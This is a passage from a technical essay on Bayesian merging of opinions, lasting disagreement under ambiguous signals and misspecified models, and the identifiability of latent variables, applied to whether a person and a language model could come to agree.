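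A little doubt changes this. Suppose the first person gives 99% to a bias of 0.30 and 1% to 0.75. The initial distance from the second person is 0.99, the same as between the sceptic and the optimist, but after 15 heads in 20 tosses it is about 0.02. Opinions merge much faster here because the first person only has to distinguish between two well-separated biases and already gave the right one some probability.

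Kalai and Lehrer later proved that absolute continuity is also necessary for merging in the theorem's sense. The main dispute is therefore over whether learners can be expected to satisfy it. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require it. On a space as large as the set of infinite coin-toss sequences, no prior has all the others absolutely continuous with respect to it, so there is no neutral standard for learners to meet. The condition also does not match an intuitive idea of similar opinions. Two learners can satisfy it if one gives an event probability 0.01 and the other gives it 0.99, but not if one gives it 0 and the other 0.000001.

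The philosopher John Earman considered the view that agreeing on which events have probability zero is part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this view makes scientists agree by definition, when the question is whether actual researchers do.

### Is merging typical?

In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) proved that if two people's priors are drawn at random, then with probability one their opinions will not merge even weakly, and each will be certain of something the other considers impossible. Since no uniform distribution exists over all priors, they proved this for a wide range of ways of drawing them.

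In the simplest case, we pick a number between 0 and 1 separately for every possible history of tosses and use it as a person's probability of heads on the next toss. This person learns nothing from the past, because their forecast after one history is unrelated to their forecast after another. In another case, each person is certain of some bias for the coin, and these biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two people chosen from this population have zero probability of being certain of the same bias.

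The result depends on how the priors vary, because its conditions require people's forecasts to remain spread out after long histories. This can happen either because the forecasts don't bunch around any one value or because they keep varying in nearly unrelated ways. People with different Beta priors would violate the conditions, since a long run of tosses would pull all their forecasts towards the observed frequency. Miller and Sanchirico consider their conditions broad enough to cover any reasonable meaning of "random". But the conditions already assume that data leave the population divided, which is much of what someone who expects merging would deny. The result does show that coherent Bayesians need some further restriction on their priors to reach agreement. Miller and Sanchirico want researchers to find such restrictions in experiments on how people learn.

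### Two possible sources of compatible priors

Learners may have compatible priors because they expect the same long-run regularities. The philosopher Zaffora Blando develops this idea in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* for learners whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such a learner regards an infinite sequence as random if it passes every test in a certain class of statistical tests, each of which a computer can specify and a typical sequence should pass. For someone certain that a coin is fair, one test is whether the frequency of heads approaches 1/2. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails passes this test but fails others, because a gambler who noticed the pattern could win without limit.

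Zaffora Blando shows that if every sequence that is random for Ben is also random for Ada, then Ben's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to hers, and he can expect his opinions to merge with hers. This result holds for most standard definitions of randomness but fails for one weak definition that does not require frequencies to settle. The person certain of 0.30 and the person certain of 0.75 have no random sequences in common.

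These results explain what compatible learners agree about, but they do not make compatibility easier to achieve. Under most of the definitions, agreeing on the random sequences is a stronger condition than absolute continuity. A person and an AI would still need some reason to expect the same regularities.

The other possible source is a prior broad enough to include everyone else's. Zaffora Blando gives the example of a learner who assigns probability 1/4 to a coin being fair and 3/4 to it having a bias of 1/3. Anything this learner considers impossible must be impossible for both coins, so the prior of someone certain of either coin is absolutely continuous with respect to this learner's prior. Likewise, a universal prior gives positive weight to every prior that a computer could calculate, so each of those priors is absolutely continuous with respect to it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff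 proposed a prior of this kind that favours simple programs.

Two learners with universal priors can weight the possibilities very differently, with one favouring green and the other grue, and still merge, because they give probability zero to the same events. The weights affect how long learning takes, but the resulting loss is limited. If a universal prior gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the process that produces the data, it gives any record at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that someone who knows the process would give it. Over an unlimited sequence, the learner's total loss from not knowing the process is therefore at most 100 bits.

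No computer can calculate a universal prior. If one could, it could also generate a sequence that makes every one of the prior's forecasts wrong. This sequence would be computable, so the prior should learn to predict it, which is a contradiction. Any learner that a computer could simulate must therefore fail to learn some computable processes, and different learners may fail on different ones. This limit applies to AIs, which run on computers, and also to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Universal priors show that merging does not require similar starting weights, but people and AIs can at best approximate them.

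### A person and a language model

A person and a language model would first need the same data for their opinions to merge. A model learns from more text than anyone could read, while a person sees and handles many things that the model encounters only in text. The merging theorem doesn't cover learners with different data. Aumann's theorem covers some of them, but it assumes a common prior. A person and a model come closest to sharing data when they read the same document or take part in the same conversation.

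Learners who share data may still take in the evidence differently. Ordinary conditioning assumes that a learner becomes certain of each observation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. For example, Ada might hear a coin land and think it is 80% likely to show heads. Under Jeffrey's rule, she works out what she would believe in each case and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each case. If she starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, her probability of heads on the next toss would be 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, so her new probability is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

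Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, proves that opinions also merge under a form of Jeffrey's rule in which the evidence is uncertain but solid. According to Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, this requires that both learners come away from each observation with the same probabilities for what they observed, and that they not expect those probabilities to rise or fall on average. Stewart and Nielsen extend the result to sets of priors, which can represent a community or one person with imprecise beliefs. When the evidence is more fluid, so that a learner's reading of it may depend on earlier beliefs, Huttegger finds that merging does not generally occur. A person and a model looking at the same blurred photograph may well disagree about what it shows, so their evidence could easily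 fail to be solid.

The theorem also assumes that both learners update by conditioning. A language model with fixed weights does this automatically in one sense, because its next-token probabilities determine a single prior over endless texts, and its forecast after any passage is that prior conditioned on the passage. The evidence that models do not treat coin tosses as exchangeable is compatible with this, since the theorem allows any prior.

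But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it drops the oldest tokens to make room for new ones, it becomes a Markov chain with a long memory and fixed transition probabilities. Two such models with different probabilities would assign different long-run frequencies to some phrases. Like the people certain of 0.30 and 0.75, they would not converge however much text they read. Further training can change a model's probabilities by adjusting its weights to reduce prediction errors, but the theorem does not cover that process.

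People do not condition exactly either, but their disagreements are poor evidence of this, because ideal Bayesians can also move apart after seeing the same data. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became more confident in their original views. Nielsen and Stewart show when this can happen to ideal Bayesians. Suppose one learner gives a claim a higher probability than another does. The first learner's probability rises and the second's falls exactly when the first thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true and the second thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. If they start with equal probabilities, they move apart regardless of which learner holds which of these views.

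In one of their examples, Ada gives an event G a probability of 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.9. They also toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. A match means that either G occurs and the coin lands heads, or G does not occur and the coin lands tails. Before seeing the coin, both give a match a probability of 1/2. After they see heads, Ada's probability of a match is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.9. They agreed about the match before this shared observation and disagree widely after it, even though both reasoned correctly.

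It is harder to say whether a person and a model agree on which events have probability zero. The usual output layer of a language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so it rules out no finite text. That isn't enough to establish agreement, because the people certain of 0.30 and 0.75 also rule out no finite sequence. Absolute continuity depends on the infinite future, so no finite test of a learner's forecasts can establish it. A model and a person could make identical forecasts for a thousand observations and still have incompatible priors, because their later forecasts could differ.

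Finally, the theorem sets no time limit on merging and gives no general rate. The sceptic and the optimist needed 10,000 tosses to reach a distance of 0.06, even though they had only one parameter to learn, the same family of priors and perfectly clear evidence, but their probabilities for the next toss were close after a few hundred. A person and a model in a conversation share far less data than this about most topics, so any agreement between them will depend heavily on what each had learned beforehand.

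## Agreeing on predictions while disagreeing about the parameter

Weapons inspectors count suspicious readings to find out whether a country has a secret programme. Two inspectors could agree on how likely the next site is to give a suspicious reading and still disagree about whether the programme exists. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) worked out when this can happen to ideal Bayesians who share unlimited data.

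### An ambiguous signal

The world is in one of two states, A or B. Ada and Ben see the same endless series of signals, each of which is either "a" or "b". They are unsure how often "a" appears in each state, whereas the standard model of learning assumes they know. Given the state, each judges the signals exchangeable and so has a prior over the long-run frequency of "a". Ada's prior has density f_A if the state is A and f_B if it is B. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that these densities have full support, meaning they are above zero at every frequency from 0 to 1, so Ada rules out no frequency in either state.

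As the signals accumulate, Ada learns their long-run frequency, ρ, which is all that exchangeable signals can tell her about the state. If her prior probability of A was π, Bayes' rule gives her a final probability of

P(A) = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ)).

Ben's final probability has the same form, with his own prior and densities. Full support also makes their beliefs about the signals compatible in the sense the merging theorem requires, so both end up predicting "a" with probability ρ. But the ratio of densities is always finite and above zero, so their final probabilities always depend on their priors over the state.

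Suppose Ada and Ben both spread 99% of their probability evenly over frequencies within 0.01 of 0.7 under A, and within 0.01 of 0.3 under B. They spread the remaining 1% evenly from 0 to 1, in case they have misunderstood the signals. The density is then 0.01 + 0.99/0.02 = 49.51 inside the narrow band and 0.01 outside it. Ada starts with a probability of 0.9 for A, and Ben starts with 0.1.

| Long-run frequency of "a" | f_A/f_B | Ada's final probability of A | Ben's final probability of A |
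|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4,951 | 0.99998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1/4,951 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

A frequency of 0.5 is equally unlikely in both states, so Ada and Ben end with the same beliefs about A that they started with. They agree that the next signal has an even chance of being "a", but further signals will not bring them closer on A. Before seeing any data, each saw only about a 1% chance that the frequency would fall outside both bands, so each expected that they would eventually agree.

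### Expecting the other to fail

A small change removes even that expectation. Suppose Ada centres her bands on 0.72 and 0.28, while Ben centres his on 0.68 and 0.32. Ada is 99% sure that, if the state is A, the frequency will fall between 0.71 and 0.73. A frequency in that range would make her almost certain of A. But 0.72 lies outside both of Ben's bands, so if he saw that frequency he would conclude that he had misunderstood the signals and return to his prior. Ben expects the reverse, that he will learn the state and Ada will not.

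This happens even if they agree about the state at first. If both start with a probability of 0.5 for A, each is about 99% sure that their probabilities will end up nearly 0.5 apart. An earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), proves that under full support, shared signals must increase disagreement for some pairs of priors. It suggests that something similar happened in the dispute over Iraq's weapons, where people who believed the weapons existed presumably treated contrary reports from inspectors as biased.

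Such expectations can change what people do. Suppose an asset will pay 1 if the state is A and nothing otherwise. A buyer thinks the probability of A is 2/3, the owner thinks it is 1/3, and the buyer sets the price. Buying now at 1/3 gives the buyer an expected gain of 1/3. If the buyer waits for the signals, there is a 2/3 chance of learning that the asset is worth 1 while the owner still values it at 1/3. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the buyer waits. In the standard model, both would expect to agree after the signals, so the buyer would gain nothing by waiting and would trade at once.

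### Fragility, tails and the medium run

The example illustrates a general theorem. Every standard model, however confident its learners, can be modified by adding a vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals that leaves both learners almost certain they will disagree permanently. The size of this disagreement does not shrink with the uncertainty. Each learner's confidence that it will find the truth is robust, since it approaches 1 as the uncertainty disappears. But to expect agreement, each learner must also be confident that the other will find the truth, and the added uncertainty removes that confidence.

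The theorem shows that some kinds of uncertainty are damaging, but not how common they are. If Ada and Ben have identical narrow bands, for instance, a little uncertainty does little harm. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider learners for whom more "a" signals never count against A. Agreement is still fragile for these learners, but they assign lasting disagreement a substantial probability rather than near certainty.

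The second result concerns smoother kinds of uncertainty, where the answer depends on how quickly the densities fall away from each learner's best guess. Suppose Ada's best guess for the frequency is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, while Ben's guesses are 0.6 and 0.4. If the state is A, Ada expects a frequency of 0.8. That is 0.2 away from Ben's guess for A and 0.4 away from his guess for B, so he will take it as evidence for A.

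If Ben's densities are normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.05, those distances are four and eight standard deviations. The evidence then favours A by a factor of e²⁴, or about 26 billion, and narrower curves would make the factor larger. But if his densities fall as the inverse square of the distance, the factor is (0.4/0.2)² = 4 however narrow they are. Starting from even odds, Ben then ends with a probability of 0.8 for A, while Ada is nearly certain of it.

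In general, for densities of this kind, a small uncertainty preserves agreement only if the tails fall exponentially or faster, not if they fall polynomially. Polynomial tails are a natural choice for someone who is unsure how uncertain to be. For example, someone who uses a normal curve without knowing its width may end up with a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails. The disagreement shrinks as the best guesses get closer. With guesses of 0.72 and 0.68 under A, the factor would be 100 and Ben would end at 0.99.

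The third, more reassuring result is that if the learners would agree in the standard model, a small enough uncertainty keeps them close together for any length of time we choose before they separate. We can see this with the narrow bands centred on 0.72 and 0.68, priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and signals that are "a" exactly 72% of the time.

| Signals so far | Ada's probability of A | Ben's probability of A |
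|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 25 | over 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | over 0.999 | 0.52 |
| 3,000 | over 0.999 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | 0.10 |

To identify the state, either learner only needs to tell a frequency near 0.7 from one near 0.3, and twenty-five signals are enough for that. Telling 0.72 from 0.68 takes thousands of signals, and Ben doesn't start to doubt that he understands the signals until then. Learners with modest amounts of data may never reach this point, but checking after 100 signals whether Ada and Ben agree would give no warning of what happens with more data.

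### Whether learners should rule anything out

These results all depend on full support. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by considering how a standard learner responds to surprising data. Suppose someone is certain that the frequency of "a" is 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, and 550 of the first 1,000 signals are "a". The evidence favours A by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁷, even though 550 is more than ten standard deviations below the count expected under A. If the frequency stays at 0.55, this learner becomes ever more certain of A and keeps forecasting "a" with probability 0.7. A learner with full support would move its forecast to 0.55.

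They also give everyday examples. A university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Two more papers there would strengthen a candidate's case for promotion, but 2,000 more would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective. Similarly, detecting nuclear residue at three sites suggests a weapons programme, but detecting it in every building suggests that the detector is faulty.

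In defense of the standard model, people often know what a signal means. A laboratory that has run a test on thousands of patients with confirmed diagnoses knows the test's error rates, so two doctors who use the test have little room to interpret its results differently. Two learners are also guaranteed to agree if both rule out the same frequencies and no frequency is possible in both states. Assuming full support seems more appropriate when nobody has checked the signals against known cases, as with most evidence about what other people value.

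### When every available model is wrong

So far, each learner has considered the true frequency possible, but real models usually leave something out. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) cites the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who have never seen a social scientist write down the full truth before analysing the data. Climate scientists say much the same about their own models.

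Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a learner with a wrong model eventually confines its beliefs to the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average extra loss, in bits per observation, from forecasting with the candidate instead of the true probabilities. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to models with infinitely many parameters, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating* extends it to dependent observations, such as the words in a text.

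Two learners with different wrong models can therefore settle on different answers. Suppose Ada and Ben record waiting times at a clinic. The true distribution is exponential with an average of 10 minutes, so most waits are short and a few are very long. Both wrongly assume that the distribution is symmetrical. Ada fits a normal distribution by minimising the total squared distance between the waits and its centre, which puts the centre at the mean, 10 minutes. Ben fits a Laplace distribution, which minimises the total absolute distance instead, so his centre is at the median, 6.9 minutes. More data will make each of them more certain of their own answer, so the disagreement will remain.

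Here their forecasts differ too. Ada thinks half of all waits exceed 10 minutes, but only 37% do. Either learner could notice a problem, because both fitted curves give negative waits a probability of over 15%. But a learner who notices may still keep the wrong model. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), a learner switches to a rival model only when the rival fits sufficiently better, and a wrong model can survive competition from the correct one even with infinite data.

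Two learners who see the same signals can become certain of different states. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, Ada thinks that the frequency of "a" is at least 0.75 under A and at most 0.25 under B. Ben agrees about A but, in one version, thinks the frequency under B is at most 0.01. If the true frequency is 0.245, Ada becomes certain of B. The closest frequencies Ben allows are 0.75 under A and 0.01 under B. The KL divergence from the true frequency is 0.81 bits per signal for 0.75 and 0.84 for 0.01, because each "a" is strong evidence against a frequency of only 0.01. Ben therefore becomes certain of A.

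A learner whose best candidates are equally good may not settle on one. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) illustrates this problem, which it calls Berk's paradox, with a fair coin. If a learner considers only 0.45 and 0.55 as the probability of heads, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.55 by 11/9 and each tail divides them by 11/9, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is typical, and it gives odds of about 500 million to one in favour of one value, even though both are equally wrong.

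Autzen discusses a version in which the learner's forecasts are correct. The learner considers every bias except 1/2, and asks only whether the coin favours heads or tails. After many tosses of a fair coin, the learner's estimate of the bias is very close to 1/2. But the probability the learner assigns to the coin favouring heads is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such learners who each tossed a fair coin many times would make nearly identical forecasts, but one could be 95% sure that its coin favours heads while the other is 95% sure that its coin favours tails.

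Learners can also influence their own data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) describes an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A student's second performance is independent of the first, so it tends to be worse after a good start and better after a bad one. An instructor who doesn't realise this will conclude that criticism works. A colleague who understands the effect could watch the same lessons and reach a different conclusion. *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) gives conditions under which learners with different wrong models stay entrenched in their disagreement.

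### Doob's guarantee and its exceptions

A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 gives some reason to hope that a broad enough prior will avoid these problems. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. If the true parameter is drawn from the learner's own prior, and different parameter values imply different distributions of the data, then with probability one the posterior concentrates on the true value.

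The theorem holds because an endless record of independent observations determines their distribution, which identifies the parameter. The learner's probability that the parameter lies in a given range is a martingale, so it converges, and with all the data it must converge to 1 if the parameter is in that range and to 0 if it isn't. The theorem doesn't cover Ada and Ben's state because any frequency of "a" can occur under both A and B.

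Doob's guarantee covers a set of parameter values to which the learner gives probability one, but it may not cover every value. Someone certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 satisfies the theorem's conditions but will be wrong about any coin with a different bias. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes that the theorem gives no way to tell whether a particular value is in the set. This hardly matters for a coin or a die, where a learner will converge on the true value from any prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it, but it matters much more when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

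*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes an example Freedman constructed in 1963, in which a learner in effect estimates the probabilities of a die with infinitely many sides. The true probabilities follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, so a quarter of the rolls show a 1. The learner's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of these true probabilities, but the learner still becomes certain that the parameter is 3/4. Very large numbers are so rare that they barely affect whether a candidate distribution counts as close to the truth, but they can strongly affect its posterior probability. In a topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a true distribution fail in this way.

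Bayesians objected that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman replied with a prior that a practising statistician had proposed for estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. For some symmetrical error distributions with three peaks, the estimate keeps jumping between two wrong values on either side of the true one, while the average of the measurements would converge on the true value. They concluded that in problems with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

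They also connected this failure to disagreement between learners. Under a continuity condition, a prior finds the truth for every parameter value if and only if every other learner is sure that their forecasts will merge with the forecasts of someone who holds that prior. This kind of merging is weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's. So if Ada's prior can miss the truth, Ben could have a prior that leaves him unsure their forecasts will merge.

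Statisticians have since found safer priors. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) recounts a 1960s theorem by Lorraine Schwartz, which shows that the posterior converges to the true distribution if the prior gives positive probability to the set of candidates within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of it, however small. The prior in Freedman's example could fail even though it met a similar condition with a looser definition of closeness. Checking Schwartz's condition for a person's prior over human behaviour, or a language model's prior over texts, would be very difficult.

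### Ratings of harm

Developers often try to teach an AI about harm by collecting people's judgements. Suppose 60% of raters say that a comforting lie to a grieving friend is harmful. A person and an AI who have seen thousands of these ratings will both predict a 60% chance that the next rater says "harmful". In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the ratings are the signals, and whether the lie really is harmful is the state.

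The person might think that raters mostly respond to harm, and so consider a figure of 60% four times as likely if the lie is harmful. Starting from even odds, the person would then assign a probability of 0.8 to the lie being harmful. The AI might think that raters call most dishonest acts harmful whether or not anyone suffers, and so consider 60% equally likely either way and stay at 0.5. A million more ratings would confirm the 60% more precisely but would not bring the two probabilities closer together.

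The two learners might also have different wrong models. If the person explains ratings by the damage an act does and the AI explains them by how upsetting its description sounds, both could predict ratings of everyday acts fairly well, but they would differ about a politely worded fraud. Ratings of many such cases could expose the difference, but only if each learner's model can represent what the other has noticed.

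People could try to calibrate the ratings by asking raters about acts whose harm is not in dispute. If 95% of raters call poisoning a well harmful, both learners gain some evidence about how raters respond to harm. But to apply this to the comforting lie, they have to judge which settled cases resemble it. The person might group it with other kindnesses and the AI with other deceptions, and they would then expect different ratings if the lie were harmful.

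## Which hidden structures data can pin down

Learners can also disagree about which latents exist. Suppose Ada explains pupils' marks by verbal ability and numerical ability, while Ben explains them by general ability and a leaning towards numbers. Whether any amount of data could settle their disagreement depends on identifiability.

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observables. In the notation of *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021), if p(x; θ) = p(x; θ′) for every x, then θ = θ′. Models with several latent variables rarely meet this standard, because swapping the names of two latent variables, or measuring one in different units, doesn't change any prediction. Researchers therefore ask whether a model is identifiable up to a class of transformations, meaning that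 any two versions of the model that fit the data equally well differ only by a transformation in that class.

| Transformations that remain | What learners may still disagree about | What translates |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and scaling | Names and units | Each latent separately |
| Relabelling and an invertible function of each latent | Names and measuring scales, such as decibels or sound pressure | Each latent separately |
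| Rotation | Which directions in the space of latents count as latents | Only the whole set |
| Any invertible linear map | The directions and the angles between them | Only the whole set |

### Rotating two abilities

Suppose Ada's latents, verbal ability V and numerical ability N, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(V² + N²)/2).

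Ben's latents are general ability, G = (V + N)/√2, and tilt, T = (N − V)/√2. They are Ada's axes rotated by 45 degrees. Since G² + T² = V² + N², the density has the same form in Ben's latents, so they are also independent and normal with variance 1. Each learner then has a formula for every test.

| Test | Ada's formula | Ben's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 50 + 10V | 50 + 7.07G − 7.07T |
| Arithmetic | 50 + 10N | 50 + 7.07G + 7.07T |
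| Word problems | 50 + 6V + 8N | 50 + 9.90G + 1.41T |

Both learners expect every test to have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and they agree on the covariance between each pair of tests. For reading and word problems, Ada computes a covariance of 10 × 6 = 60, and Ben computes 7.07 × 9.90 − 7.07 × 1.41, which is also 60. Means, variances and covariances fully determine a normal distribution, so no number of marks could support one learner's model over the other's. The same holds for any other angle of rotation.

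Ada can work out either of Ben's latents, but only by using both of hers. If a head teacher asks Ben to raise verbal ability and leave numerical ability alone, he has to raise G and lower T by the same amount. He can't learn from the marks that "verbal ability" means this combination.

The rotation works because the normal distribution is round. If V and N were uniform between −1 and 1, the pupils would fill a square, and Ben's axes would run along its diagonals. A pupil in the corner with the highest G would always have a T of 0, so G and T would not be independent and Ben's model would fail. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that linear mixtures of independent latents determine those latents, up to relabelling and scaling, if the latents are not normal. The method for recovering them is called independent component analysis (ICA). *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive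 Learning* (2018) describes Comon's proof as a great advance on classical factor analysis, which could not determine the rotation.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Comon's result applies only when the observables are linear functions of the latents. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the function relating them can be any smooth, invertible one, infinitely many sets of independent latents fit the same data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version in which each latent in the alternative set depends on every latent in the original set.

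We can build such a rival for the uniform case, where a plain rotation failed. We convert each ability to the normal score with the same percentile, rotate the scores by 45 degrees, and convert them back to percentiles to get the new latents. A pupil at the 90th percentile for V and the 50th for N has normal scores of 1.28 and 0. These rotate to 0.91 and −0.91, which are the 82nd and 18th percentiles. If the pupil's V drops to the 60th percentile, both new latents change, to the 57th and 43rd percentiles. The new latents are independent and uniform, like the old ones, and a suitable nonlinear formula produces the same marks from them.

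Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape and position. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those runs without labels for the true factors. They concluded that a learner needs some built-in preference among models, and that this preference must suit the data.

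### Extra information that narrows the choice

One remedy is to observe something else that changes the latents, such as the time, a class label or an experimental condition. Suppose a second school has pupils whose verbal ability varies more, with a variance of 4 instead of 1, while everything else stays the same. Ben's latents, which were independent in the first school, now have a covariance of half the difference between the variances of N and V, or (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Ada's are independent in both schools. If the learners require latents to be independent within each school, the data now support Ada's latents over Ben's.

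This also works for nonlinear mixtures. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), data identify the latents up to relabelling and an invertible function of each if the extra variable changes their distributions in sufficiently diverse ways. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes that the extra variable must take many distinct values, and the usual proofs need 2n + 1 values for n latents, or 21 for ten latents.

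Interventions are another source of variety. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 result for latents that influence one another linearly and mix linearly into the observables. One perfect intervention on each latent is enough to identify them all, and in the worst case all of these interventions are necessary.

A learner can also identify the latents without the extra variable by assuming sparsity, meaning that few links connect latents to tests. In Ada's account, reading depends only on V and arithmetic only on N, so her three formulas contain four links, while Ben's contain six. A learner who prefers fewer links will choose Ada's latents. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions of this kind about the mixing can identify latents. But if every test drew on both abilities, Ada's formulas would also contain six links, and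 this preference would not favor her latents.

### Comparing classes of things

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, apply these ideas to concepts that a learner finds by comparing classes, as a child might compare sharks with turtles. Each class involves only some of the concepts. The concepts produce an observation, such as an image, through an unknown smooth function. This function must be invertible, so that the observation determines the value of every concept behind it. The concepts must also be independent once the class is known, and the learner must prefer models with few links between classes and concepts.

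Their first theorem concerns pairs of classes. If sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "shell" and "ocean", a learner can separate the concepts unique to sharks from those that turtles involve. It can't yet separate "predator" from "sleek body", because the two always appear together.

To identify concepts individually, the second theorem requires what Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has that concept and the remaining classes together have all the others. Adding sardines satisfies this for "predator", because turtles and sardines are not predators but together cover the other concepts (ocean, shell and sleek body). Satisfying it for "sleek body" requires a predator that isn't sleek, such as an octopus. When every concept meets the condition, the data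 identify each one up to relabelling and an invertible function, which is enough to translate each concept separately between learners. Concepts that do not vary with the class, such as lighting, can be identified only as a block unless the learner makes further assumptions.

Structural diversity seems a reasonable condition, and when it fails for some concepts, the first theorem can still help with others. The independence condition is harder to accept. Birds with longer wings surely tend to have longer feathers, yet Zheng and colleagues suggest that wings and feathers become independent once we know that an animal is a bird.

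The learned concepts correlated more strongly with the true ones in synthetic data that met the conditions than in data without the required structure. The researchers also used five sets of real images, including clothes, animal faces and flowers, and varied one learned concept at a time to see how the image changed. For pullovers, three of the concepts appeared to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. The researchers named these concepts by interpreting the pictures themselves, so the test shows that some learned concepts make sense to people, but not that people would have arrived at the same set.

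### Concept modulation models

Yi and colleagues offer a more general framework, in which an attribute, such as a school or a treatment, changes the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts produce the observation. They define the attribute potential as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a set of concept values under one attribute and its probability under a reference attribute. They prove that if two models in the same class fit every observed attribute, some transformation turns one model's concepts into the other's and preserves all these potentials.

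Suppose one training programme raises the average V by 1 and another raises the average N by 1, with normal distributions as before. The potentials are V − 1/2 for the first programme and N − 1/2 for the second. If programmes only shift averages in a rival model too, its potentials must be linear functions of its own latents, apart from a constant, and must equal V − 1/2 and N − 1/2 for every pupil. Its latents are therefore linear functions of Ada's, which rules out the bent alternatives. Ben's rotation still fits, because he can say that the verbal programme raises G by 0.71 and lowers T by 0.71. If the school ran only the verbal programme, the data would fix V, up to its units and zero point, but a rival model could still bend N.

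The general guarantee in this example is identifiability up to an invertible linear map plus a shift. Identifying individual concepts requires further assumptions, such as independence within each condition. The framework reproduces several earlier theorems that make such assumptions.

Yi and colleagues' theory also addresses what learners will predict in new conditions. Two models can match under every observed attribute and differ arbitrarily under a new one unless something ties the new attribute to the old ones. If each programme changes a separate mechanism and leaves the rest alone, the potentials add up. Learners who agree about pupils who took either programme must then agree about pupils who took both, even if the learners' latents differ by a rotation. The theory does not cover interventions that set a concept to an exact value, and its support comes from proofs rather than experiments.

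### Two networks with the same predictions

Language models have a structure that gives a guarantee without any assumption about the world's latents. The last layer represents the text so far, x, as a vector f(x) and each possible next token, y, as a vector g(y). The model's probabilities satisfy

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)),

where y₀ is any fixed token. If f(x) has d dimensions and d of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, we can solve these equations for f(x). A second model with the same number of dimensions and the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so its vectors must be a linear transformation of the first model's. The condition on directions is easy to meet, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

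*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to models with different numbers of dimensions, but only for the parts of the vectors that affect the output. Even a perfect predictor's internal state can vary in directions that don't affect its output, as *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out.

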